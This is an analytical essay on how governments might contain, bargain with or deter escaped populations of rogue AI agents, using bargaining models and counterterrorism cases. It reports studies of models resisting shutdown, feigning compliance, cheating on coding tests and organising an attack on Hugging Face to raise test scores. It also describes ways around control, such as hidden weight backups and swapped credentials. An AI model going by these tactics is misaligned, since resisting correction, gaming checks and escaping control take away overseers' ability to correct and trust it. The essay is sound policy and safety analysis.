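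Monitoring software doesn't get tired, but people still have to deal with what it finds. Suppose a hosting company runs a million agents for its customers and 100 of them are rogue. A detector that catches 99% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags one honest agent in 1,000 will produce 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If staff check every alarm, most of their work is wasted, and they may start to skim. If the company shuts down every flagged agent automatically, about ten honest customers lose service for each rogue agent it stops, and the company will come under pressure to turn the system off. A better detector would help, but someone has to keep paying for it after several quiet years.

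Public patience also runs out in wars against human groups, so delay favours a state only when the group wears out faster than the state's willingness to continue. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 after almost 20 years, and the Taliban took Kabul even though they had lost far more fighters than the United States had lost soldiers. Individual Taliban fighters could tire, but the movement kept recruiting new ones.

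Delay would probably favour defenders less against rogue agents than it does against most militants. It would still help if the agents' access expired quickly, or if the defenders' systems improved faster than the agents did. Otherwise, five quiet years would age a militant group but leave a stored model unchanged, and by then a finance ministry would be questioning the money spent on monitoring.

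## Negotiable aims: whether a settlement is possible

Containment can end if the group wants something the state can grant. Until then, pressure limits the harm and makes fighting on less attractive, so the group may settle for less than it first demanded. Britain contained the IRA for almost thirty years before the Good Friday Agreement, which gave Irish republicans a share in governing Northern Ireland but not the united Ireland they had fought for. If a group has no negotiable aims, the state must keep up the pressure until the group collapses or wears out. Rogue AI agents may never wear out, so a government would have even more reason to ask whether they would settle.

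### How terrorist groups end

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, traced 648 groups that were active at some point between 1968 and 2006. Of these, 268 ended and most of their members gave up terrorism. Another 136 splintered and 244 were still active, according to RAND's short brief on the study, also titled *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008). Politics was the main cause in 43% of the 268 endings, policing in 40%, victory in 10% and military force in 7%. Politics therefore ended about 115 groups, or 18% of the 648.

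"Politics" includes groups that gave up violence without a formal deal, such as Gracchus Babeuf, a French group that carried out several attacks in 1990 and 1991 in protest at the Gulf War. Jones and Libicki also assigned each group one main cause for its ending, although they think most groups end for several reasons and that arrests can push a group towards politics. The figures for groups strong enough to fight an insurgency are easier to interpret. Of those that ended, nearly half negotiated a settlement, 25% won and 19% were defeated by military force.

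Settlement is more likely when a group's aims are narrow. Jones and Libicki rank aims from keeping things as they are, through changing a policy, a border or a government, to ruling several countries or remaking society. Most groups that ended through politics wanted a new policy, territory or government. Al-Qaeda wanted to rule Muslims across the Middle East in a single state, which no single government could have granted. Some groups never settle, and religious groups are especially persistent. Only 32% of them had ended by 2006, compared with 62% of all groups (counting those that splintered). However, Jones and Libicki found no correlation between the breadth of a group's aims and how long it lasted, so narrow aims may affect how a group ends more than when it ends.

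### The settlement in El Salvador

The FMLN, a coalition that left-wing guerrilla groups formed in 1980, fought El Salvador's government for 12 years in a war that killed about 75,000 people. It wanted democracy, land reform and an end to repression by the army and police. By the end of the war it had more than 12,000 fighters and controlled a third of the country.

Neither side could win. In November 1989 the FMLN occupied wealthy districts of the capital, but it could not hold any city for more than a few weeks. The Soviet Union was withdrawing its support for the guerrillas. The United States, which gave the government more than $6 billion during the war, threatened to cut off aid unless the government negotiated.

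The talks, which the United Nations oversaw, took 21 months and produced five agreements:

1. In April 1990, in Geneva, the two sides agreed on how to negotiate.
2. In July 1990, the FMLN demanded the abolition of the army. The two sides could not agree on this, so they put it aside and accepted UN monitoring of human rights.
3. In April 1991, they agreed to limit the army to external defence and create a civilian police force.
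4. In September 1991, the FMLN stopped insisting that the government abolish the army or merge it with the guerrillas. In return, the government agreed to shrink the army, purge its officers and let rebel families keep land they had occupied.
5. In January 1992, they signed the final accords at Chapultepec Castle in Mexico City.

The army was the hardest issue, but the two sides could compromise on it. The FMLN wanted the army abolished, and the government instead cut it from its wartime strength of 40,000 soldiers to 28,000.

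Both sides then broke parts of the agreement. In December 1992 UN observers certified that the FMLN had given up all its weapons, but five months later a secret arms cache blew up by accident. The FMLN admitted to another 114 caches in three countries, whose contents included surface-to-air missiles. The government kept two of the security forces it had promised to abolish, under new names, and by the end of 1994 only 40% of the people entitled to land had received titles.

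The peace held anyway. UN observers were there to deal with each breach, and the FMLN had a political future to protect. It won 25% of the vote in 1994 and became the largest party in the national assembly in 2000. Jones and Libicki cite a study of peace settlements which found that talks almost always failed unless a third party helped enforce or verify the result.

### Why bargaining fails

The usual way to analyse such talks is the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies it to AI. Suppose that a group and a state are fighting over some resource, that the group would win with probability *p*, and that the fighting would destroy a share *d* of the resource. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the group and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the state. Both sides do at least as well from a deal as from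 war if the group's share, *x*, satisfies

$$p(1-d) \le x \le 1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

This is the bargaining range, and its width is *d*, the share that war would destroy. If the group has a 30% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resource, the range runs from 24% to 44%. If pressure cuts the group's chance to 10%, the range falls to between 8% and 28%. This is how degradation improves the terms a state can get. (A threat of more pressure can have the same effect, if the group believes it.)

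War always destroys something, so there is always a deal that both sides should prefer to fighting. In the theory, they may still fight for two main reasons. One is private information, which means that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and it may gain by bluffing. If both sides think they have a 65% chance of winning, and war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, each will demand at least 52%, and no division can satisfy both.

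The other reason is that a side may be unable to make a believable promise, particularly when the balance of power is changing. Suppose the two sides must divide a resource every year for ten years. The state has an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 30% chance from next year on, and war would permanently destroy 20% of the resource. If the state attacks now, it can expect 64% a year, or 6.4 years' worth in total. If the state waits, the group can demand new terms next year and leave it no more than 44% a year. Even if the group conceded everything in the first year, the state would end up with less than five years' worth.

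So the state attacks, although both sides would do better if the state received 70% every year. The group cannot credibly promise this, because by next year it will be strong enough to demand more. Goldstein's examples of this kind of motive include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

### Why bargaining with AI may be harder

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that both problems would be worse between humans and AI systems that are about as capable as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. The systems' strength would be hard to judge, because benchmark scores are a poor guide to the odds in a conflict, and there has never been such a conflict to learn from. Researchers still understand little about how these systems reach their decisions. Humans and AI systems might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who assume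 that software can only be a tool may see no need to bargain with it.

Some of this is also true of militants, who hide their numbers and bluff. A state fighting a rogue AI population would have one advantage if it had the weights, because it could study the same model in a laboratory. But the state would not learn from this how many copies were running or what they controlled.

The problem of promises looks more serious, because AI systems may gain power much faster than any army, and Goldstein expects some of their gains to come in sudden jumps. He cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often keep bargaining through a gradual shift in power, so the jumps are the greater danger. Even without jumps, the slow pace of human diplomacy would make a settlement harder. El Salvador's stalemate lasted through 21 months of talks, whereas a rogue population that doubled every 12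 days would be more than five times as large after a month.

Settling some of the issues the two sides would most want to discuss would also change the balance of power between them. An AI system could demand more later if humans let it improve itself, and so could humans if the system accepted an off-switch. Compromise on these issues is hard because even a limited concession strengthens the side that receives it in the next negotiation.

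Goldstein also worries that such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree on limits, often without saying so, because each side has civilians and cities that it wants the other to spare, but AI systems may have neither. He suggests several remedies, including better measurement of AI abilities, a cap on their growth and a physical territory for AI systems, such as Antarctica. He also suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they struggle to act together. This might make a war less likely, but it would also make a settlement harder to reach, because the state would have to negotiate with each kind separately.

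### Small contracts instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a way around the problem of promises in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*. They start from current law, which treats an AI system as property. Its owner may delete or retrain it at will, with the backing of the police and courts. A capable system with its own goals therefore has reason to attack first, and so do the humans who expect it to. In their model, to "attack" means to try to disempower the other side permanently, and to "ignore" means to leave the other side alone. Attacks by humans include shutting the system down or retraining it.

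| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. If the other side attacks, attacking back earns 1,000 instead of nothing. If the other side does not attack, attacking earns 5,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, yet both end up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked.

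A treaty not to attack would not help, because if either side broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it. A legal right not to be deleted is not much better, according to Salib and Goldstein. Such a right takes from humans whatever it gives to the AI system, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw it. It also fails if the assumed payoffs change slightly. If a one-sided attack earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer from humans could both satisfy the AI system and leave humans better off than if they ignored it.

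Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it, as corporations can. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, more than a successful attack would be. Peace then becomes a stable outcome. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking.

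The argument works only for a patient player. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for a fraction *r* less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only

$$\frac{3}{r},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, that allows a discount of about 20% a year, which many investors would accept. With one trade a week, it allows only 3%. Bigger trades would relax the condition, but an agent that expected a 10% chance of removal every week, and cared only about its own future, would have little reason to wait for any of them.

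The most common objection is that rights would make AI systems richer and so more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system of moderate power could use its earnings to become strong enough to attack without risk. They reply that the law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and that a system with property would have something to lose by disobeying. They also argue that conflict is nearly certain without rights, so the worst that rights could do is delay it and make it more destructive. That follows from the table, but anyone who thinks humans can keep control of such systems at reasonable cost will reject the table.

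Humans may also run out of things to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system far better than people at everything could still gain by hiring them, if that freed its scarcest resource for more valuable work. Whether it would gain depends on which resource is scarcest. People don't need AI chips to live, so a system short of chips could pay them to look after its servers. People do need energy, so a system short of energy would do better to keep it all for itself.

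### Offers to a model inside a company

Most of the deals researchers now discuss are much smaller and concern models that a developer still controls. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the idea of offering a model money or computing time in exchange for evidence of its own misbehaviour, such as an admission that it had tampered with safety tests. The philosopher Will MacAskill has argued that a misaligned AI system might prefer a deal to attempting a takeover.

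Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, would stop lying to experimenters if it had a chance to object to tasks. In one version, objecting also earned a donation of up to $4,000 to causes the model chose. The model took this deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on the welfare of its models.

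This shows that an offer can change what a model does, but not that the model wanted money. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that AI systems need only act as though they can make deals. On that view, what the systems respond to matters whether or not they have feelings, but there is little evidence about it. One anecdote is that Claude draws fractals when free to use computing time as it likes. The researchers Transformer interviewed all wanted regular experiments in which people make real offers and honour them.

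A model already has good reason to treat any generous offer as a test, because developers often place models in invented situations without telling them. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that companies mark genuine statements with a tag they never use falsely, and compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. This would burden companies, because many current tests depend on deception.

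Payment could also encourage scheming. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might scheme to have evidence to sell. Salib pointed out that a model may also gain little by confessing, because the company will probably retrain it or not release it.

A company is in a good position to bargain with an AI model it runs. It can make the same offer to every instance, check much of what they say against its own records and decide what happens to them afterwards. It would lose most of these advantages if the model escaped.

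### Deals with an escaped population

A government would first need something to offer. Money and computing time are easier to divide than a holy city or a form of government, so they are easier to compromise over. Most of the rogue agents in the *AI 2027* scenario pursue income, so they would have negotiable aims. But no sum would fully satisfy an agent instructed to make as much money as possible. It would take a monthly payment and carry on with its frauds, unless the payment depended on its stopping. Other agents might want something that costs almost nothing to provide. The ones that attacked Hugging Face in July wanted better test scores, which OpenAI had full power to grant, but the company did not know that they had organised.

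Investigators may find it hard to learn what the agents want, whereas the FMLN broadcast its views on its own radio station. When Transformer's reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it might want from a deal, it mentioned human credibility but said it could not tell whether this reflected anything real. Investigators could run the same model in a laboratory to see which offers changed its behaviour. This would show them something about the model's general tendencies, but an escaped agent's goal might come from its instructions or notes, which the laboratory copies would not have.

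A settlement also requires someone who can commit the whole population to it. Human movements often have no such person. The Real IRA broke away from the main IRA during the peace process and killed 29 people at Omagh in August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement. Identical copies might do better. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with the same goals, if they can coordinate, are best thought of as a single decision-maker. Such a population would have no rival commanders or generation of younger radicals.

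Claude 3 Opus did not always take the deal, even though its weights were the same every time. If a quarter of a population of 1,000 agents refused an offer, the remaining 250 could grow back to 1,000 in about three and a half weeks, given a replacement rate of 0.5 a week and a removal rate of 0.1. Agents that talked to one another might converge on a single answer, as the July agents largely did. But a dormant copy would not have heard of the agreement, and if the weights were public, anyone could start a new population that had agreed to nothing. A settlement would be worth much more if the agents that accepted it also helped to find the ones that had not.

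A state can fight a leaderless swarm of AI agents, but it can't easily sign an agreement with it. Goldstein writes that his analysis applies equally to one powerful agent, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones. That may be right about the causes of war, but it seems too hasty a claim about settlements.

A settlement would also need to give each side a reason to keep its word. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems no right to copy or improve themselves, since a sudden rise in their numbers or abilities would upset the balance on which peace depends. A rogue population copies itself by definition, so it would have to give up the ability that lets it survive attacks, and nobody could verify that it had. The FMLN hid 114 arms caches from UN observers, and a spare copy of the weights would be much easier to hide than bulky weapons.

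Inspectors could, however, check where the agents were running. A government might offer them a fixed amount of computing power in a monitored data centre, renew it each month and stop if the population kept growing elsewhere. Like Salib and Goldstein's contracts, this replaces one large promise with many small ones. But once the agents moved in, the government could switch them all off the next day, so they would be safer keeping a hidden copy elsewhere. Having that copy might even make them more willing to accept the offer, but the government would not have disarmed them.

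There is still a reasonable case for optimism, because an agent that wants little and expects to lose should be easy to satisfy. In the bargaining model, with a 5% chance of winning and 20% of the resource at risk, the agents should accept anything above 4%, and the state should be willing to give up to 24%. But if the state could remove the agents with little loss, the range of acceptable settlements would shrink to almost nothing, and officials would probably prefer to remove them. An offer makes most sense for a population that is too weak to win but too hard to remove, which is also the kind that a government would otherwise have to manage.

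Giving a rogue AI population computing power in a settlement could encourage more escapes. Other agents, or people with an open-weight model and a spare computer, would learn that an escape leads to free computing power. Governments that pay ransoms to kidnappers have the same problem. Developers would do better to make offers to their models before any escape, which avoids the problem provided that they reward honesty and not proof of scheming.

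## Deterrence: whether threats change behaviour

A government that can't reach a settlement with a group may still deter it from its worst acts. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to harm something the actor values, and deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed. Both try to change the opponent's decision while leaving it able to act. Killing a militant or deleting an AI agent removes the ability to act, so it can stop even an opponent that can't be deterred.

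### What a threat needs

A threat of punishment works only if the target values something the state can harm, hears the threat and believes it. The target must also connect the punishment with its own conduct, and expect the state to spare it if it complies, because a target that expects to be punished either way has no reason to comply.

These conditions fit into one line of arithmetic. Suppose that an attack would bring the attacker a benefit *B* with probability *s*. Punishment would cost the attacker *C*, and its probability is *q*<sub>1</sub> if he attacks and *q*<sub>0</sub> if he does not. The threat deters him when

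$$(q_1 - q_0)\,C > sB.$$

Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of gaining 100 and would lose 200 if punished. If the state punishes 40% of attackers and nobody else, an attack brings an expected loss of 80 for an expected gain of 50, so it isn't worth making. If the state also punishes a quarter of the people who hold back, holding back has an expected loss of 50. Attacking then adds only 30 to the expected loss, and the threat fails. Denial can restore deterrence if better defences cut the chance of success to 20%, because the expected gain falls to 20 and the attacker is again better off holding back. All these probabilities are the attacker's own estimates, so a punishment he has never heard of doesn't deter him.

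### Can a state deter terrorists?

After the September 2001 attacks, the US government's National Security Strategy held that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), by the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva, disputes this. It responds to three common arguments against deterrence: that terrorists are irrational, that they are so committed that they do not fear death, and that a state has nowhere to strike back at them.

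They respond to the objection that terrorists are irrational by arguing that terrorist groups rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. For example, groups took up suicide attacks because these had won concessions from democracies. Deterrence requires only that a group give some weight to what it could lose.

Commitment is a harder problem for deterrence, since a suicide bomber on the way to the target has little left to fear. But the bomber depends on financiers and other helpers, who may be less committed and have more to lose. A large attack also takes years to prepare, and in the early stages success is so uncertain that the threat of a modest punishment may put people off. Planning for the September 2001 attacks began as early as 1996. The most committed members care about their cause above everything else, so a state can threaten the cause. In 1996, after an Israeli offensive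 had driven 400,000 Lebanese from their homes, Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. The agreement limited the conflict, but Hezbollah went on fighting Israeli troops in Lebanon, and the two sides went to war in 2006.

Many militant groups have known bases, and states that make it a priority do find members of the others. A state can also set back a group's cause without finding anyone, for instance by helping the government the group is fighting. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that no threat can deter a highly committed group that wants exactly the opposite of what the state wants. For the United States, they put only parts of al-Qaeda in that class.

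Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim autonomy in the southern Philippines and let foreign jihadists train in its camps. In 2000 the Philippine army captured its main base, but the group kept fighting. After September 2001 the United States threatened to list the MILF as a terrorist organisation, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. Meanwhile, the group stood to gain some of the autonomy it wanted through peace talks with the Philippine government. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. It later gave the army intelligence on Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that funded itself mainly through kidnapping.

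The two governments used force against Abu Sayyaf itself. In the first half of 2002, about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops took part in an operation that killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings.

The groups differed from the start, which weakens the comparison's apparent support for deterrence. The MILF had a cause that the government could partly satisfy, whereas Abu Sayyaf mostly wanted ransoms. Some of the threats also came too late to explain the MILF's promise, such as an American warning in 2003 that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid. Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about why the peace talks improved. They are more confident that the threats turned the MILF against al-Qaeda's allies, and the timing broadly fits.

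### Threatening gangs face to face

Evidence on street gangs is better, because enough cities have tried the same kind of threat for researchers to compare the results. In "focused deterrence", police, social workers and local residents meet gang members in person. They explain which acts, usually shootings, will bring a crackdown, and they offer help with jobs, housing or addiction. If one member then shoots somebody, the police crack down on the whole gang.

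*Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations of such programmes, all but one in the United States. Nineteen found a notable fall in at least one type of crime. None was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous studies found smaller effects. An evaluation that compared Boston with other cities linked the city's original programme to a 63% fall in youth homicides. When Boston revived the programme in the 2000s, researchers compared the targeted gangs with similar gangs in the city and found a 31% fall in shootings.

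An update by Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, covers 50 evaluations, nine of them randomised. Crime was 23% lower than in the comparison groups overall, and 16% lower in the randomised trials. The programmes also included job offers and appeals from neighbours, and nobody has separated their effect from that of the threat. Still, few threats satisfy the conditions for deterrence so well, since gang members hear the threat in person, see the police carry it out on others and can avoid it by not shooting. If crime fell by only 16% in the best trials, a state should not expect much from vaguer threats against targets it can't meet in person.

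### Would an agent mind being deleted?

The obvious punishment for a rogue agent is deletion. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to use "I" for one of several things, including the weights, the running instance and the goal. Although the training texts expressed no wishes or values, the models became more likely to reject a proposal to end whatever they had learned to call "I". Models that identified with their running instance rejected its termination 52 percentage points more often than before, and models that identified with their weights rejected the deletion of the weights 45 points more often.

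The results changed when an identical copy would take over the work. Models that identified with their weights, model family, goal or preferences then approved their own shutdown between 74% and 95% of the time, compared with 47% for the untrained models. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that how strongly a threat of deletion affects a model depends on its training, and that someone could train a model to be indifferent to it.

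Agents may also have trouble meeting the other conditions. They can read a public warning more easily than most fugitives can, but a dormant copy can't read it. An agent might dismiss a real warning as a test, just as it might dismiss a generous offer. It would also know that the state can't delete a backup nobody has found.

Managed-threat doctrine makes it harder to spare those who comply. A militant who stops fighting often ceases to be a target, whereas a rogue agent remains a target for as long as it runs. If defenders remove the same share of all rogue agents every week, quiet agents face the same risk as violent ones. In the formula, *q*<sub>1</sub> then equals *q*<sub>0</sub>, and the threat does not deter violence, however severe the punishment is.

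Defenders could fix this by going after the worst agents first. In the copying model, with a replacement rate of 0.5 a week and a carrying capacity of 10,000, suppose the weekly removal rate is 0.6 for agents that attack hospitals and 0.3 for agents that only earn money. The attackers die out and the others settle at 4,000. This would happen even if no agent understood the threat, because the lineages that attack hospitals shrink while the others grow. But the state would have to tolerate 4,000 agents and be able to identify the attackers.

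### Deleting one copy for another's attack

Suppose copy B breaks into a hospital's computers and investigators delete copy A by mistake. This mistake is easy to make because copies of one model tend to write alike, choose the same tools and make the same errors. Their accounts, passwords and server addresses may differ, but copies can swap these in seconds.

Deleting A gives the other copies no reason to behave, since A had done nothing. B has lost nothing either, unless it cares what happens to A. If the copies don't mind being deleted as long as others carry on their work, the threat would fail even if investigators caught the right copy every time. If each copy starts an average of 0.5 new copies a week, a population of 1,000 starts about three an hour, so it would replace a deleted copy in about 20 minutes.

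Police can deter shootings by punishing a whole gang for one member's shooting, because gang members know one another and can restrain the person most likely to shoot. Copies of an AI on separate servers may have no contact, but the threat of group punishment might still deter them. If copy A expects copy B to reason as it does, A may conclude that B will probably make the same choice. A would then treat punishment of the whole group as a consequence of its own decision. Nobody knows whether rogue agents would reason like this, and copies with different notes and tasks might decide differently anyway.

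### Threatening the goal that copies share

A threat to the goal that the copies share can work even if no copy cares about its own survival. For example, 1,000 copies might all earn money for a single fund, and a government might promise to freeze a tenth of the fund after each attack on a hospital. An attack by one copy would then set back every copy's goal, including the attacker's. Investigators would need to show only that one of the copies was responsible, not which one.

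Agents that sacrifice themselves for a shared project, as some did in the July attack on Hugging Face, might be especially sensitive to a threat to penalise the whole group. For example, OpenAI could have warned them that one break-in would void every agent's test score.

Threatening the agents' goal works only if the government knows what the goal is and can obstruct it. It can't freeze Bitcoin if only the agents hold the key. If the agents want only to keep copying themselves, obstructing their goal means deleting them, which the government was already trying to do.

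Large populations also make it risky to punish everyone at once. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 0.1% chance of ignoring the warning, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If the government then seizes the whole fund, the other 999 have nothing left to protect. Taking a tenth at a time avoids this problem. It doesn't prevent a false flag, in which a rival attacks a hospital and frames the population.

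### How current models respond

Punishment did little to stop the worst offender in a simulated town described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). The town's ten agents, built on xAI's Grok model, could steal, punch, intimidate and set fire to buildings. In one study, victims and witnesses could report crimes from anywhere, and the system punished an agent if it could prove the report. After 49 of the 57 punishments, the punished agent reoffended before the run ended, typically within an hour of game time.

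One agent, Anchor, received 54 of those punishments. It had instructions to provoke conflict and treated a report against it as more conflict in its reasoning, so it was close to a committed fanatic. The other nine agents look easier to deter. In an earlier study, they committed 39 crimes over five runs without punishment, 18 when punishment depended on witnesses, and nine when a signed record of every action could prove a report. This is weak evidence because each version had only five runs and few victims reported anything. Two of the researchers also designed the record system.

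Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave models 20 coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Three of the five models in the main experiment cheated. Those three cheated 67% of the time when threatened with shutdown and 68% of the time without the threat. A note saying that a human auditor would review every change reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75%, but had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. These comparisons were exploratory, and the main tests of pressure and the auditor's note found no statistically significant effect after correction. Clearer instructions worked far better. When told that the specification took priority over the tests, none of the models cheated in 280 further attempts.

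Threats can also make behaviour worse. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to give 15 models decisions about the models' own future, such as whether to carry out a shutdown. The models showed some resistance in 26% of cases, ranging from 4% to 64% depending on the model. They resisted and blocked what the user wanted in 24% of cases when facing deletion and 12% when facing a milder restriction. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers told an agent managing a company's financial files that it would be dismissed if the company kept losing money, and found that such pressure could lead models to take risky actions.

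In these experiments, the agents could avoid harm to themselves only by misbehaving, so the results don't show that deterrence fails. A well-designed threat lets an agent avoid harm by behaving well, and few experiments have tested one. Results are also mixed across the studies that Zhang and colleagues review. A threat of deletion increased covert misbehaviour in one model under a particular prompt, but a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on rule-breaking in another study. Models that expected oversight behaved better in some settings and worse in others.

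### Why a more cautious answer proves little

If a model answers more cautiously when a researcher adds a threat to its prompt, that doesn't show it can be deterred, because it may have treated the threat as a hint about the answer the researcher wanted. Ozer and Nti asked models to choose between a small sum now and a larger one later. Telling the models that they were under pressure raised a standard measure of impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when they had just answered the same questions without being told this. Ozer and Nti attribute the larger increase to models treating a repeated question as a request to answer differently.

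A model's statements are also a poor guide to its behaviour. GPT-5.6 never chose a dishonest shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated on 103 of 120 coding tasks. In 43% of the cases where Zhang and colleagues found resistance, the model appeared to comply in conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which even strong models often gave in as much to pointless threats as to ordinary ones, while other models seemed never to give in. Neither kind of model appears to weigh costs and benefits.

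Better evidence would come from experiments that measure how agents behave as the chance and severity of punishment vary, include pointless threats for comparison, and do not punish agents that comply. Even then, the results might not apply to an escaped agent that someone had retrained.

### Should anyone threaten AI systems?

In an essay on controlling the options open to AI systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith urges great caution about threatening them, for moral and practical reasons. He defines a threat as something people do mainly because the AI doesn't want it, so deleting a rogue agent to stop its attacks would not count.

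His moral concern is that AI systems may have interests that matter. He finds it especially disturbing to threaten beings that people have created and given no fair way to opt out. He thinks punishment should at least meet the standards that apply to people, such as being humane, being proportionate and taking account of what the offender understood.

The practical concern with threats is that an agent may carry them out, making the world worse by someone else's standards even when doing so no longer serves any other purpose. Carlsmith thinks conflicts of this kind between powerful agents are basically the worst way the future could go, and he doesn't want humans to start them.

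States threaten criminals every day without such results, and Carlsmith admits that the game theory is complicated. But criminal law mostly threatens individuals with limited penalties. A threat to ruin whatever thousands of copies are working for would be closer to what he fears, and copies also seem most likely to heed that kind of threat.

Carlsmith would rather reward AI systems for cooperating. Trager and Zagorcheva also stress that deterrence includes an offer, because the state must leave the target better off for complying. A government could, for example, let a rogue agent run under supervision if it stopped copying itself and reported other agents. To avoid rewarding invented reports, Carlsmith suggests looking for evidence that people can check independently. The agent would still have to believe the government's promise, which is as hard as in any settlement. Carlsmith is most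 optimistic about offers to weaker systems, since a system that could take what it wanted by force would have little reason to accept one.

### Making attacks fail

Denial requires much less of an agent than punishment does. The agent doesn't have to fear anything or trust anyone, as long as it avoids attempts that are likely to fail or to take too much effort or too many resources. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend denial against every type of terrorist group, including those that no threat of punishment can deter.

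The simulated town gives this some support. In one version, the system blocked every attempted crime, and the agents were told so in their instructions. The nine agents other than Anchor had together committed 39 crimes when nothing stopped them, but in this version they attempted only one. Anchor tried 36 times and failed each time.

Attackers who give up on one target may choose another. Terrorists bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because American buildings in the Middle East had better security. In one run of the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues allowed a limited amount of each crime, and agents that had used up their allowance of intimidation turned to punching. The July agents did something similar when they attacked Hugging Face instead of handing in the answers they had, because they expected a check on their records.

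Failure also has to cost something. Leaving punishment aside, an attempt that costs *c* is worth making whenever

$$sB > c.$$

If a break-in is worth $1,000 to an agent and an attempt uses $5 of computing time, the agent should keep trying until its chance of success falls below 0.5%. Human burglars give up much sooner because a failed attempt can put them in prison. Defenders can make failed attempts more expensive for agents by closing the account or blocking the server behind each one.

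A good defence stops an agent that attacks anyway, so denial does not depend entirely on the agent's judgement. This makes denial the more reliable kind of deterrence against copies, for as long as the defences hold. Carlsmith warns that people may be unable to foresee or even recognise the strategies of a system far more capable than they are. Partial defences would still help by making an attack less attractive to the system.

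### People and companies that help

Rogue agents that rent servers and move money through banks depend on people, who can lose their income or their freedom. Trager and Zagorcheva recommend concentrating on terrorists' financiers because financiers have assets that a government can find and seize.

The same reasoning applies to companies that rent out computing power. At the prices given earlier, an agent on a single A100 chip pays its host about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. If regulators caught a careless host only 5% of the time, a fine of $180,000 to $350,000 would cancel out that revenue. A large company could easily pay this, so the threat would be credible. The fine would have to be larger if the host had many such customers.

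Officials could use focused deterrence to deliver the warning. They would meet the companies that own most of the powerful chips, explain what checks they expect and state the penalties for neglecting them. They should also promise not to punish a company that carries out the checks and reports a rogue agent, because otherwise a company that found one would have a reason to keep quiet.

Regulators would be unwise to rely only on a host's own records. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the town. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own side, upheld none of the 42 complaints and upheld all 55 false accusations it made against others. The same cheating achieved nothing when the other organisations could check a shared record themselves.

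Threats won't deter some helpers. The owner of a hijacked computer doesn't know it is running a rogue agent, and a host in an uncooperative country may ignore foreign regulators. If a population ran entirely on stolen computing power and kept its money in Bitcoin, a government might have nobody to threaten.

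## Self-improvement and the worst attack a tolerated threat could make

A rogue population that no government can threaten or bargain with may still be tolerable if it stays weak. That depends on the two remaining premises of containment, that the group improves no faster than the people fighting it and that the country could bear its worst attack. Either premise can fail while the other holds. For example, a group could fall further behind its opponents every year and still become able to do more damage than the country could bear.

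### Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons

Human groups have found it hard to build weapons of mass destruction, even with money and scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had both in the early 1990s. It spent millions of dollars on a plant to make the nerve agent sarin by the tonne, but leaks and accidents kept it from ever working as planned. The sect's attempts to make biological weapons failed.

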